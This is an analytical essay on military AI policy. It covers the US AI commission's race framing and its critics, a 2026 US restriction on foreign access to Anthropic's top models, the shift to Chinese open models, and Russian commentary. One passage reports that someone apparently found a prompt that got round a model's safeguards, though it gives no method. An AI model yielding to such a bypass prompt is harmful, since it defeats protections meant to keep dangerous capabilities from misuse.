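The commission expected AI to speed up and automate warfare, leaving less time to calm a crisis, and warned that opposing systems could interact in untested ways. It also thought competition could push states to field new systems before they were ready. But it expected this mainly of rivals, and assumed that the Pentagon's own testing would remain sound under the same pressure. The main dispute is whether a country can field AI quickly enough to compete and still test it properly, and the commission gave too little evidence to justify its confidence on this point.

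The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several dozen countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons instead. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* describes the commission as rejecting a ban because it doesn't trust China and Russia, then recommending racing ahead in an "ethical" fashion. This is a fair description of where the recommendations lead, but it is too simple, because defining an autonomous weapon would still be a problem even if Washington trusted both governments completely.

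Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies technology and war, criticized the commission's premises. She wrote for the AI Now Institute about six that the commission left unexamined, and Hendrix (2021) later interviewed her in *AI and National Security*. The commission's prose is easy to criticize in this way because its summary opens with "convictions" and ends with a series of things that "we know".

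The report states as fact that progress in AI gives a significant advantage to whoever moves first. Yet Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that AI is often open-source and spreads rapidly, which should help countries that come later. Work had said in 2015 that he could live with fast followers.

Like these critics, Larina and Ovchinsky refused in their 2015 article to treat American leadership as a neutral goal. But they objected to American dominance and wanted Russia to respond with urgent high-technology countermeasures. The Nation objected to the race itself, and the ban it discussed would restrain Russian weapons as well as American ones. Suchman's method is just as awkward for a Russian strategist, who would have to explain why Russia needs to match whatever the Pentagon builds. A Russian writer could therefore quote all three critics accurately in support of a policy that at least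 some of them would reject.

### American control over the best models

In 2021 the commission focused mainly on controlling chips and the machines that make them, and noted that it would be hard to stop algorithms from crossing borders. Five years later the US government tried to control access to the models themselves. On 20 June 2026 Ovchinsky posted a translation of an *Economist* editorial under the headline "AI has given America enormous new power".

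Eight days earlier, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Someone had apparently found a prompt that got round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone but maintained that the fears were exaggerated. *The Economist* thought the legal basis was unclear and the ban unlikely to last. It was more interested in the precedent, because access to the best AI could now depend on the president's decision.

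They compared the situation to sales of fighter aircraft. The United States kept the F-22 for itself and sold the F-35 to its allies, and it might now keep the best models, offer the next best to allies and sell weaker ones to everybody. It also had perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. But its leverage was limited, because Anthropic had said that 80% of its use came from abroad, and the American industry depended on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories.

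The passages in bold italics include the line about the Oval Office, a warning not to drive other countries towards China, and the closing advice to build up strength instead of complaining. That advice is for American allies in Europe and Asia. Ovchinsky is not offering it to Russia, though a Russian reader may take it seriously.

The translation has one serious error, which turns an argument for government control of dangerous models into an argument against it. The Russian text describes models that could disable infrastructure or help to make pathogens as too dangerous, like nuclear weapons, "for use for state purposes". Only states own nuclear weapons, so the English almost certainly had "public use" or something similar.

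Ovchinsky's introduction only identifies the article, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, generated the commentary after the translation. The commentary praises the editors for seeing that Washington must choose between security and sales, but says they underestimate how easily the technology will leak. That criticism may be right, but the chatbot is an odd choice of commentator for a post about the dangers of relying on another country's AI.

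Ovchinsky's post of 21 July 2026 shows how quickly customers can bypass a gatekeeper. The post is a translation of a *Washington Post* report on American companies that had begun to use Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Ovchinsky or an editor italicised the finding that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models handled almost half of American traffic in the last week of June, up from 16% at the start of the year.

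OpenRouter is especially popular for open models, so the figure does not mean that half of all American AI use had moved to Chinese models. Greg Osuri, the report's most enthusiastic convert, also had a commercial interest. He had spent almost $12,000 on Anthropic's Claude in May and switched to GLM-5.2 after the restrictions on Fable. He runs a cloud company on whose network a million tokens from GLM-5.2 cost $4.40, compared with $25 from Claude Opus 4.8. A better sign of wider use is that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all offered Chinese open models to their customers.

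The Russian version confuses the cause of the shift. It describes Chinese models gaining influence after Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable, but Osuri's story makes sense only if the restrictions drove customers away. It also calls Fable an "anthropogenic" model, which looks like another uncorrected machine translation of "Anthropic".

The post also includes the other side of the argument. Its italicized passages include the accusation by American laboratories that Chinese companies copied their models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. AT&T refused to use Chinese AI on security grounds, and Republican lawmakers were investigating companies that used it.

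If Chinese developers can stay this close, a first-mover advantage in AI is smaller or shorter-lived than the commission thought. But it hasn't disappeared, since the strongest American models still did better on programming tests, according to the *Post*.

### Russia's own military AI

Open Chinese models give Russia a way around American control, but not a reliable one. The July post includes a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its models. Running the models also requires chips, and Western governments restrict chip sales to Russia.

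The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found it hard to judge how much military AI Russia had. According to its report *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), Russian officials talk a great deal about AI in combat, but it is often unclear whether the defence ministry has used it, even in Ukraine. CNAS also expected sanctions and export controls to make Russia's goals harder to reach.

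CSIS's more recent *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a state-led command structure and a presidential commission on AI. But Russia has had most success with AI in companies that serve both civilian and military customers. They have larger and more varied data than purely military firms, can test software in real conditions and keep retraining their models. This resembles the partnership with business that the American commission recommended, and suggests that government orders alone are not enough.

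Ovchinsky argues that Russia lost an early lead in AI. In September 2026 he told the nationalist outlet Tsargrad that Soviet work on AI had been far ahead of American and Chinese work at the time. He gave the example of Pobisk Kuznetsov, a scientist who designed a "system of mathematical management of society" that Ovchinsky said could run the armed forces and economy of a huge country. According to Ovchinsky, the Soviet leadership refused to approve the plan in 1988 because it feared a bad reaction in the West.

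These are Ovchinsky's own words, not a translation, but the historical claim is weak. The Soviet Union never adopted the system, so he is comparing a plan with working technology, and he offers no test or result to support the claim. By 1988 the Pentagon's DARPA had also spent five years funding autonomous vehicles and battle-management software under its Strategic Computing programme.

He also presents political permission as what Russian developers lacked. They now have it, along with a presidential commission, but they still need chips, data and somewhere to test their software.
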